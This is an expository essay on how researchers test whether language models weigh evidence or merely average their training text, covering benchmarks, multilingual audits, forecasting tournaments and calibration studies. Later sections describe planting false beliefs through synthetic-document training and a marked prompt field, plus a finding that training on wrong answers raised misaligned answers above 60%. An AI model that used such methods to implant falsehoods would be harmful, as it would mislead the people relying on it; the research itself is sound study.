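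In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 1,094 questions about facts on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They supplied no documents. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions. Models gave both accounts about 15 percentage points more often when the number of documents supporting the less common account was one standard deviation higher. This is roughly what text averaging predicts about which views a model mentions. The result doesn't show that the models judged badly, because the benchmark treats both accounts as correct. Mother Teresa was baptised on 27 August, so a model that gives only the 26th may have the better answer.

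### When the training data are secret

The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training text, but a tester can count passages in a *proxy*, a public collection that probably resembles it. Pan and colleagues describe their results as associations because they used a proxy. There is some support for using proxies, because Ceron and colleagues found that the political stances of four pre-training datasets correlated with one another at 0.96 on average. The datasets may agree less on narrower topics, so it is safer to keep only the questions on which several collections show the same majority.

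A *completion test* checks whether a model has read a particular text by giving it the opening words and seeing whether it continues with the original. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, ran this test on Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model without post-training, and looked for the same texts in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive had at least 17 copies from 2023 of an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, and the model reproduced the article almost word for word. The archive also had nearly 10,000 pages from a Russian influence site called Reliable Russian News, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of that content. Developers filter what they take from the archive, so the model may never have trained on those pages. The failed completions do not prove this,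 though, because models can learn from text without memorising it.

Completion tests work on commercial models too. Waight and colleagues gave them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing, a co-author, later found substantially higher rates in newer models. These tests show that a view was in the training text, but not what share of the text expressed it.

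### Asking in more than one language

Asking a question in another language can change the share of text that supports each answer without changing the evidence. Russian and English writers may credit different people with inventing the radio, but the historical record is the same. A model that weighs evidence should therefore give the same answer in both languages.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, applied this idea to 21 disputed inventions and discoveries. They wrote 1,380 prompts in twelve languages and sent each one five times to eleven models. Some prompts simply asked who invented something, and others named two candidates. Two of the eleven models also coded the answers, recording which claimants each one named, but the team never used a model's coding of its own answers. Some claimants appeared much more often when the question was in the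 language of the nation that celebrates them:

| Claimant | Associated language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (airplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Wright (airplane) | English | 99% | 98% |

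Overall, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised the odds of naming that claimant by about 80% (95% confidence interval 33% to 143%), after adjusting for answer length and how dominant the claimant was. Magnetic resonance imaging served as a control because all its main claimants are associated with English, and it showed little or no language effect.

The result fits text averaging, but the team's one check on the amount of text did not support that explanation. When they added the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in the query language to their statistical model, the language effect barely shrank, from an odds ratio of 1.59 to 1.50, and article length had no clear effect. Averaging remains a possible explanation because one encyclopedia article is a poor measure of how much Russian text credits Popov.

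Naming a claimant is also different from judging that he was first. Only 4.6% of the answers presented a single inventor as settled fact. In the rest, the language may have changed who was mentioned in an even-handed answer without changing the model's view of the evidence. A writer with Russian readers has a good reason to mention Popov, even while thinking Marconi's claim is stronger. A better test would define what counts as inventing the radio, ask for the probability that each man did it first, and require every answer to be in English. The models replied in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so without that last requirement the study cannot separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's.

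False claims provide a clearer standard than disputed credit. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks online falsehoods, tested eleven chatbots on ten false claims favourable to China. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, although three of the eleven did worse in English. On claims about France, a chatbot can do better in the country's own language. Euronews (2025) cites a report in Les Echos that the chatbot from the French company Mistral repeated false information about France and its president 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. Both results make sense if a chatbot depends on the quality of the writing available in each language. But in the Mandarin test, chatbots cited different web pages in the two languages,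 so retrieval may explain much of the gap and training less of it.

Answers about politics show a similar pattern. Good Authority describes an audit in which researchers asked GPT-5.5 about politics in 38 countries, both in English and in each country's own language. The less open a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured the people in power. This difference shows that the text a model learns from affects its answers. But evidence can't settle many of these questions, so the audit doesn't show which answers a careful reasoner would give.

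### Popular falsehoods and planted ones

*TruthfulQA* (2021) was an early example of choosing questions this way. It targets *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that a model can learn by copying what people write, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Models at the time were much less truthful than people, and larger models tended to be less truthful than smaller ones. The averaging explanation predicts this if larger models match their training text more closely.

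Scores from later years are hard to interpret. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence of *contamination*, meaning that test items have entered the training data, so a high score today may come from memorised answers. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the reference answers are wrong or out of date, and that a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to say anything useful. People have also been debunking many of these misconceptions for years, so a tester can no longer assume that the false answer is more common in text.

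Older answer keys don't cover new falsehoods. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, for example, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine. For each narrative, the team wrote a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed the monastery. In mid-July they asked six chatbots with web access all 30 questions. An answer counted as a debunking only if it opened accurately, analysed the premise or the sources accurately somewhere in the text, and reached the right conclusion.

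The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time on average, and all six rejected the premise of the monastery question. The AI summaries above search results did worse, and Bing's failed more than half the time.

These results would be strong evidence against text averaging if most of the available pages had repeated the falsehoods, but NPR didn't count the pages. NewsGuard had also written a fact-check of each narrative, so a chatbot could have found one and copied its verdict without assessing any evidence. Research by Morgan Wack, whom NPR interviewed, suggests that the available sources affect how accurate chatbots are. AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones were scarce, and fact-checks in the training data may greatly improve their answers. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence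 Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes a study in which leading models graded the accuracy of claims poorly from memory but improved when the researchers supplied high-quality evidence.

Other observations are harder to explain by simple counting. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that some conspiracy theories had been debunked only in Turkish, and that a chatbot found and used those debunkings. When the team asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a warning that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, and that no audited petition data supported them. Such a warning could come from assessing the source or from repeating someone else's assessment. To find out, a tester could save every page the chatbot retrieves, remove the fact-checks, and see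 whether it still flags the weak source. A simpler version of this test would be to ask about a falsehood within hours of its first appearance, before anyone has checked it.

Comparisons between years can also mislead. NewsGuard found in 2025 that chatbots were spreading false claims at twice the rate of a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers had meanwhile made their chatbots decline fewer questions and given them access to the web. A chatbot that stops declining can repeat more falsehoods even if its judgment hasn't changed, so testers should report refusals separately.

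### Results that nobody has published

A model can't copy an answer that no text yet contains. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) came close to this condition with a benchmark called BrainBench. Each item pairs a recent abstract with a copy that has altered results, and the task is to pick the real one. The models picked the version to which they assigned a higher probability, and were right 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for neuroscientists.

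A model can succeed on this test without judging evidence, because the real result is often the usual one for that type of experiment, and an altered abstract may read less naturally. Luo, Sun and Love later trained a very small model, with 124 million parameters, on neuroscience text, and it performed about as well as the experts, which suggests that familiarity with a field's patterns helps a lot.

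Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 predict the effects in 70 survey experiments run in the United States. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for the unpublished studies, which could not have been in its training data. The second figure largely rules out memorised results as the explanation, but GPT-4 could still have based its predictions on a general sense of which messages tend to persuade Americans.

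The most useful studies are those whose results could be predicted from the best earlier trials but not from most of the writing, so the tester again has to measure text shares. A result that surprised everyone is less useful, because the earlier evidence pointed the other way and a careful reasoner would usually have gotten it wrong too.

### Forecasting tournaments

Questions about future events protect best against copied answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) gave this as a reason for launching FutureEval, which scores AI forecasts as events unfold. Metaculus reports that 173 bots in its spring 2026 tournament forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. As a benchmark, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions.

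Forecasting bots have quickly caught up with professional forecasters. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that on questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year before that. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AIs also took second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* uses another benchmark to compare AI models with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records.

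Forecasting bots are clearly doing more than looking up answers, but they could still be averaging opinions, since commentators write about elections before they happen. Preseen, which builds forecasting bots, is trying to score pundits' track records so that its bot can select which ones to use. That would be the weaker version of averaging, in which accurate sources count for more, and it may be a very good way to forecast. The best bots also combine several companies' models, and some use data that ordinary chatbots can't reach, so we can learn little from their results about how a single model produces a paragraph on aspartame.

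### Leaked answers, copied prices and base rates

Leaked answers are mainly a danger with questions about past events. Developers like to use these questions because they can learn from a bot's mistakes without waiting for the outcome. They give the bot only a snapshot of the data from before the event, but it may still have the answer if the model's training continued past the event or someone later updated a page in the snapshot. Recording forecasts before the outcome is known removes the problem. A tester who has to use past events can choose ones that happened after the model's training ended, limit searches to pages archived before the forecast date, and ask the model what happened, without search, to check whether it already knows.

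A bot can also copy a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price of a contract works roughly as a probability. If the bot repeats a market's 70% forecast, it gets the same Brier score as the market, but the traders produced the forecast. The tester can hide the price and block the sites that publish it, or record the price when the bot makes its forecast and score only the bot's improvement on it.

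Trading profits are some evidence against copying, because a bet is profitable on average only when the price is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch, another forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The second figure is less informative than it looks, because it was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and there will always be some trader with a remarkable run. Profits can also come from reading the news faster than other traders.

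A bot can score well without judging the case at hand if it knows the *base rates*, or how often events of each type have happened before. Suppose that 10 out of 100 events on a list happen. A bot that says 10% every time gets a Brier score of 0.09 without distinguishing between the events. A bot that always says 50% gets 0.25. The tester should therefore compute a *frequency-matching baseline*, the score from giving every question the historical frequency of its type. A bot that scores 0.07 on this list has improved on the baseline by 22%. The tester can also pair questions of the same type, one about an event that happened and one about an event that did not, and count how often the bot gave the first a higher probability. If ties count as half, a bot that used only base rates would get half of the pairs right.

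Using base rates is reasonable, because Bayes' rule needs a prior and the record of past events is often the best one available. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, argues that the bots' main advantage is how quickly they can research base rates and other details. An event's frequency also differs from its text share. For example, most commentators may expect a challenger to win a race that incumbents have usually won. Questions on which the base rate and the commentary disagree are therefore especially useful for separating the explanations.

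Forecasting has a more basic limit as a test of contested questions. Tesla eventually reports how many vehicles it delivered, but there is no date by which everyone will know whether aspartame causes cancer. A forecast of what a registered trial will report comes closer to the contested question. A question about what would happen to cancer rates if people gave up aspartame comes closer still, but it is both conditional and causal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute had found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts interviewed for the article expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind the top superforecasters on such questions.

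## Changing the text a model is trained on

Training experiments are the most direct test of text averaging because a tester who writes the training text can avoid two problems with counting passages in someone else's training data. The count may be wrong, and the view with more text may also have better evidence or clearer writers. The tester writes versions in which 10%, 50% or 90% of the passages support a claim, trains a model on each version, and checks whether the model's probability for the claim is close to the matching percentage.

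Researchers who train a new model from scratch can control all of its training text, but they can afford to train only small models. They can use much larger models if they train existing ones further, but those models have already been trained on an unknown amount of text about most real topics. With both methods, researchers have mostly varied how many passages assert an answer, not how good the evidence for it is. Their results can show that a model's answers don't match the share of passages asserting each one, but this may happen for reasons other than weighing evidence.

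### One right answer and one wrong one

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics in which half of the solutions were wrong. The main collections contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each shown once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced the frequencies of this text would give the correct solution a probability of 50%, which is the frequency-matching baseline.

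In one collection, every wrong solution contained a random error. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, so they were as consistent with one another as the correct ones.

With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. On a second collection, made with a different generator, the figure was 59.4%. Both figures are above the 50% share of correct solutions in the text, but moving from 50% to 59% is an update of only 1.6 decibans. With the single false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the size of the model. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, since shorter strings tend to get more probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the correct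 one got between 46.7% and 49.3%.

Training did not reward the 59%, since the average penalty on such evenly split text is smallest at 50%. One explanation is that a model can learn a single procedure for all the correct solutions but has to memorise random errors one at a time. Krestnikov started from a similar idea, that training favours whichever set of answers takes less information to store. He tested it with false rules that required 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored numbers. The correct solution's share should have risen as the rules became more complicated, but it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. The 55.6% is also an exception to the main result, because the correct solution beat the baseline even though a rule with one stored number is a single consistent rule. Krestnikov has no full explanation for this.

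The result for the consistent rule could have come from weighing evidence or from averaging text. The training text contained two sets of answers, equally common and equally consistent, and nothing that showed which was right, so a perfect reasoner who had never seen arithmetic would also have stayed at 50%. Real disputes usually offer more evidence. For example, a false claim about a sweetener may conflict with cancer registries or animal studies, and a model could learn from the conflict.

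Krestnikov also varied the text shares. When the consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred it in 72% of comparisons with the correct solution, and at 80% it did so in 90%. Against random errors, the correct solution kept more than its text share:

| Random errors per correct solution | Text share of the correct solution | Probability of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|
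| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The last two columns differ, so the model is not strictly averaging its training text. But the probability it gives to correct answers still falls steadily as the share of correct solutions in the text falls. With four errors to one correct solution, the model puts most of its probability on wrong answers.

### A scoring error that favours the truth

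Researchers usually measure whether a model prefers the truth by counting how often it scores the correct answer higher than one wrong answer. Krestnikov points out that a model can pass this test without preferring the truth.

Suppose that half of the passages on a question give the correct answer, and the other half are divided equally among ten different wrong answers. A model that only matches how often each answer appears gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 and each wrong answer 0.05. The correct answer is then ten times as likely as any single wrong answer, although the wrong answers together are just as likely as the correct one. Dividing the same half among more wrong answers would make the model look even more truthful.

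The remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the false forms:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(false form) over all false forms].

In the example, this is 0.50 / (0.50 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.50, and it stays at 0.50 however many versions of the falsehood share the other 0.50. Comparing the correct answer with only one wrong answer would give 0.50 / 0.55, or about 0.91.

The same thing can happen when the training text has only one wrong solution for each problem, because a small model may not have learned which error was in the text and will spread its probability over several. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution won 87.4% of the pairwise comparisons. It had 77.6% of the probability when Krestnikov counted only the correct solution and the one error in the text, but 59.0% when the count included every error the generator could have made.

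Another experiment isolated the problem. Krestnikov replaced the single false rule with several, choosing one at random for each problem, and trained the smallest model, with 3.5 million parameters:

| Number of false rules | Comparisons won by the correct solution | Share of the correct solution, all false forms included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.0% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 79.1% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 86.1% | 41.9% |
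| 10 | 90.1% | 38.7% |

Going from one false rule to two raised the pairwise score by 32 points but did not change the corrected share. An earlier version of the paper used this jump as its main evidence, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim. The later decline in the last column is also partly an artefact, because summing the probabilities of more strings picks up more stray probability.

The same mistake is easy to make on contested questions. People who think aspartame is dangerous may blame it for liver cancer, leukaemia or brain tumours, while those who think it is safe mostly just say that it is safe. A tester who compares "aspartame is safe" with "aspartame causes liver cancer" could find a strong preference for safety in a model that is evenly split between the two sides. Outside mathematics, testers can rarely list every false form, but they can sample many answers, sort them by side,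 and compare the totals.

Splitting probability among wrong answers also affects which answer users read. At low temperature, a model will nearly always give a correct answer that has 40% of the probability if the other 60% is split evenly among ten wrong ones. A model that averages text can therefore be right more often than the text it was trained on, because people who are wrong often disagree with one another.

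### Errors a model can learn to predict

Krestnikov ran a further series with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, keeping the set of possible wrong answers fixed at about 17 per problem and varying how errors were selected from it for the training text. When the selection was random, a model of 474 million parameters gave the correct answer 54.9% of the probability. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, a pattern the model could learn, the correct answer's share fell to 43.4%. When the error depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. The difference between random errors and the one-digit pattern persisted up to the largest model.

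The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the error that the pattern picked out, 65.1% of the total for the two. The rest of the probability that the correct answer lost went to other wrong answers, so the change may reflect less certainty about the arithmetic rather than a shift toward that particular error. Krestnikov saved only ratios of probabilities, which cannot distinguish these explanations.

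If the truth has an advantage because errors are unpredictable, then misprints and garbled figures will tend to cancel out, but a popular myth or an organised campaign will not, because its supporters all say much the same thing. Each side of a contested question usually has a consistent story too, so these experiments suggest that a model with no other information would stay close to each side's share of the training text.

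How far this applies to commercial models is uncertain, because even the largest model tested was far smaller and nearly all the text was formal mathematics. In the main collection, correct answers gained an advantage over random errors only at 86 million parameters, partly because smaller models spread probability over strings that never occurred. A model with 3.5 million parameters, trained with no errors at all, assigned the correct answer a probability of just 64.1%. Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing every "France" with "Japan" and making similar swaps. The original paragraph scored higher in only 45.9% to 48.7% of comparisons, so the models again failed to filter out a consistent falsehood. Random swaps produced too many possible paragraphs to score properly.

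### How prediction could separate truth from frequency

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that in real text, true statements tend to occur with other true statements and false ones with other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model can therefore predict the next claim better if it keeps track of how reliable the earlier claims were.

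They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events for factuality. About 2.1% of event mentions were labelled "certain-false", and two mentions from the same article both had this label about twice as often as expected by chance. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because these labels record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would also be labelled "certain-false".

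The team then built an artificial world to see what such clustering would do. Each training sequence states two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. In a fraction ρ of the sequences both facts are correct, and in the rest both are random. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are very many possible answers. A model that ignores the first fact can do no better than give the correct second fact a probability of 0.8. A model that uses the first fact to recognise the type of sequence can give the correct second fact nearly 1 in a true sequence and spread its probability widely in a false one. This lowers its average log loss by

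−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ),

which is 0.50 when ρ is 0.8 and at most 0.69, when ρ is 0.5.

Small models did learn to use the clue, but only after memorising the facts. With 99% of the sequences true, a one-layer model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches but didn't begin to separate true sequences from false ones until after about 7,500. It then became less confident in a memorised fact when a false statement came before it. Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, behaved similarly on sentences about which language a person speaks. Putting two false sentences first instead of two true ones cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.5.

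In this artificial world, however, the "true" answer is the one that occurs most often for its subject. The model identifies an unreliable passage by its disagreement with the majority, so where most text is wrong, the correct minority would look unreliable. The mechanism is more useful when it applies what the model learned about a source on one topic to another topic. If a website contradicts well-established facts about vaccines, the model could give less weight to its claims about sweeteners, even if most passages on sweeteners share its view. The model's answers on sweeteners would then differ from the share of passages supporting each view, in roughly the direction a careful reader would choose.

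For this to work, the model must also learn less from unreliable passages. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by using random strings to mark statements as reliable or unreliable. They replaced the names of famous people with invented aliases, and each marked statement told the model whom an alias stood for. Separate questions and answers about the aliases showed which marker was reliable. In one variation, a marker predicted only 95% of the time whether a statement matched the questions and answers. The model relied more on the marker than on whether each statement matched, so it absorbed the errors of a usually reliable source even though other training text contradicted them. People who trust a good newspaper do the same, and it is often sensible, but it means judging the source rather than the evidence.

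Slocum and colleagues found little sign of such trust in a more realistic test. They trained models on documents that supported a false claim, in versions where the people and institutions behind the claim were well known and credible, fictional but believable, or absent. These differences had no clear effect on how strongly the models adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some of the effects, but this changed much more than the apparent authority of the source. The idea that models give reliable sources more influence during training therefore rests mainly on a small effect in artificial data.

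### Raising the share of false text in an existing model

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) selected 52 well-established facts, paired each with one plausible falsehood (such as that Marseille is the capital of France), and wrote both versions in the style of news, forum posts, encyclopedias and other text. They then took Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that already gave the right answers and trained them on this material, with false versions making up 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of it. Each fact had only one false version, so splitting the false text among different claims could not inflate the score for the truth.

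At a false share of 10%, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% they gave it 27–33% of the time, and at 90% and 100% more than 55% of the time, with a peak of about 64% in the largest model. Between a quarter and a third of the answers were typically ambiguous, matching neither version. If 30% were ambiguous throughout, the false answer's share of the remaining answers would be:

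| False share of the new text | False share of the clear answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7–13% |
| 50% | 39–47% |
| 90% and 100% | 79–91% |

That is close to what we would expect from text averaging, and the models' earlier knowledge seems to have limited the change only modestly. But the figures are rates over many answers, so they don't show whether the probability for each fact matched that fact's share of the text. The models' preferences also stayed stable for long stretches of training and then shifted quickly, which doesn't look like a running average. Common, concrete facts changed more than specialised ones, which is odd if facts with more earlier text are harder to change.

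The passages asserted in several styles that the capital of France was Marseille, but they offered no new evidence. A careful reasoner who knew France would have had little reason to change its mind and would have concluded that the passages were unreliable. Here the models behaved more like averagers, though prediction training gives a model no way to discount text it is trained on.

### Thousands of documents with one false premise

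In *synthetic-document training*, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports that all treat one false claim as true, and researchers train another model on them. In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents for each claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used the higher temperature when writing recipes and defended it in arguments with another model. For most claims, telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles reduced the effect only slightly.

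Models usually adopted a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the researchers asked about the claim directly. Varied documents had a much larger effect on questions several steps removed from the claim, such as an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The amount of text therefore seems to affect direct answers even when the additional text adds no information, as text averaging predicts.

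Plausibility also mattered, as the probability that the model gave a false claim before it was trained on the claim explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well the claim took hold. The claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law took hold only partly. The model used it in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that contained it. Bayes' rule requires this kind of resistance when the prior is low. Averaging can also explain it, because the training data usually includes much text that contradicts an implausible claim. Separating the two explanations would require false claims that contradict equal amounts of earlier text but differ in how badly they conflict with everything else the model has learned.

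*Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) also found that training models on documents that flag a claim as false makes the models believe the claim. The effect appeared in every model tested, including GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5, and extended to claims labelled as fiction. *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026) likewise reports that models trained on documents explicitly marked as fictional still believed the documents' main claims.

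This result is a problem for both explanations. A model that weighed evidence would not become more confident in a claim because a document said it was false, and text averaging, as defined here, would count the document against the claim. Counting mentions of the claim would explain the result better. Mayne and colleagues suggest that training is biased towards representing claims as true, and that a model can learn the negation but tends to lose it under further training. Testers in this kind of experiment should therefore record how often the text mentions each claim as well as which side each document takes. Ordinary training cannot work entirely this way, since current chatbots reject many myths that must often have appeared in their training text in debunkings.

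Training can also change a model's written answers more than its preferences among multiple-choice answers. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then gave wrong answers to new questions in its own words, but still gave higher probabilities to the true answers on multiple-choice versions. Testing only its written answers would have missed this preference.

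The researchers also compared two ways of teaching a model the same false outcome for each of 12 recent events. One set of training answers came from a model told to assert the outcome and never admit that it was false. The other came from a model given a detailed account of a world in which the outcome had happened. Both sets covered the same types of question at similar length, but training on the second generally replaced the true version more fully, according to a measure of the trained model's internal activity. Strict averaging can't explain this difference, because the false outcome had the same share of the text in both cases. The detailed account wasn't better evidence either, since the researchers had invented it.

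Training a model on falsehoods can have side effects. As the mathematics answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. Any test that uses such training therefore needs a second model trained on matching true text, so that the tester can tell whether the first model changed a belief or became less honest in general.

### False facts supplied in the prompt

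Synthetic-document training requires a new model for every set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a marked field of its prompt. They trained it on thousands of facts, each placed in the field and followed by a document that took the fact for granted. Then they filled the field with false facts that had not appeared in training.

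An answer counted as a success only if it acted on the false fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 9% of the time. When it went along with the fact, it nearly always mentioned the prompt. The success rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When a user challenged the adopted facts, they were less stable than facts learned through ordinary synthetic-document training.

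The added training text had no passages supporting the new false facts, so how often they appeared there cannot explain why the model accepted them. The model had learned a general habit of relying on one field in the prompt, and a single sentence in that field could override what it had learned from earlier text. This counts against the claim that language models always answer by averaging text, but it doesn't show that they weigh evidence, because the field contained only an assertion, with no evidence. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model directly for using the facts without citing the prompt. This raised the success rate further, but they warn that the rate then became a less trustworthy measure of belief, because they had trained the model to score well on it.

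## Adding evidence of known strength to the prompt

A tester who cannot retrain a model can still control what it reads just before it answers. If the evidence is in the prompt, the tester can compare how far the model moved with how far Bayes' rule says it should have moved. The procedure is as follows:

1. State the hypothesis so precisely that it is clear which observations would count for it or against it, and keep the wording fixed.
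2. Ask for its probability before giving any evidence.
3. Add one item of evidence and ask again in a fresh conversation, so that the model doesn't see its own earlier answer. Repeat this for each further item, keeping the earlier items in the prompt.
4. Convert each change in probability into decibans.
5. Ask each question several times and average the log-odds, because a model's stated number varies from one attempt to the next.
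6. Repeat the series with the items in a different order, and once with a passage that has no bearing on the hypothesis.

New evidence should move the model's probability in the right direction, by an amount proportional to the strength of the evidence. Closely related evidence should move it more than loosely related evidence, and the final probability should not depend on the order in which the evidence is presented. If a model moves from 0.20 to 0.36 after reading a trial with a Bayes factor of 4, the direction is right, but the odds have risen by a factor of 2.25 instead of 4, or 3.5 decibans instead of 6.

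Checking the size of a model's update is the hard part, because the tester has to know how strong the evidence is. The tester can calculate this exactly for coin tosses. Nobody knows the exact Bayes factor of a biology experiment, but with thousands of hypotheses already known to be true or false, a tester can check whether those that get larger updates are true more often. For medical trials, testers usually rely on expert reviewers to judge the strength of the evidence.

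### Biological experiments with a withheld result

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark of 96,000 biological hypotheses, half of them true. Each predicts the result of a real experiment, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. Others are about which genes cancer cells need to grow, or which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. For each hypothesis, the researchers withheld the experiment's result and showed the model up to 16 other results. Some were closely related, such as the same drug's effect on the same gene in different cells, and some were irrelevant.

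GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 could partly tell the true hypotheses from the false ones. Their AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true hypothesis gets a higher number than a randomly chosen false one, was 0.737 and 0.752, where guessing would give 0.5. The paper describes their Brier scores as not significantly better than the 0.25 that a model gets by always answering 0.5, but the full results show that they were worse on average, at 0.288 and 0.277, with both 95% intervals entirely above 0.25. Opus 5 did beat the constant forecast on genetic variants, with a score of 0.202.

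The main problem was that the hypotheses turned out true more often than the models predicted, which the team calls underconfidence. The low probabilities may be reasonable given the source data, where only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant change, and the cells need the gene in about 10% of the tested pairs of gene and cell line. A model that accounts for these rates should start low, but the team had balanced the benchmark so that half of the hypotheses were true. Telling the models to start from 0.5 improved their calibration only modestly and made them worse at ranking the hypotheses.

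The team also used known outcomes to shift and stretch each model's log-odds, which hardly affects the ranking. This lowered the Brier scores to 0.206 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 0.200 for Opus 5. Both models' answers therefore contained useful information about which hypotheses were true, but on the wrong scale, so the original Brier scores alone didn't reveal it.

### Underconfident, but overreacting

The models also overreacted to evidence. A model can be underconfident and still overreact, because its probability can be too low at every stage while each change is too large. Suppose a hypothesis has a true starting probability of 0.50 and a new result provides 3 decibans of evidence for it. The probability should rise to 0.67. A model that starts at 0.10 and moves by 6 decibans, twice the correct amount, ends at 0.31, which is still far too low.

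To measure overreaction, the team sorted each model's updates by size. For each group, they compared the odds that the hypotheses were true with the odds for hypotheses that started at similar probabilities but were barely updated. If the updates are the right size, hypotheses raised by 6 decibans should have odds four times as high. The *slope* β is the change in the actual odds, in decibans, for each deciban of update. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they are too large. If the hypotheses that a model raised by 6 decibans had odds only 2 decibans higher, the slope would be about 0.33.

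All the models had slopes below 1. Qwen3, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, had the lowest slope, 0.13, when it answered without reasoning. Its updates were about eight times too large. A version of Qwen3 that the team had trained on the task had the highest slope, 0.89. GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5 fell in between.

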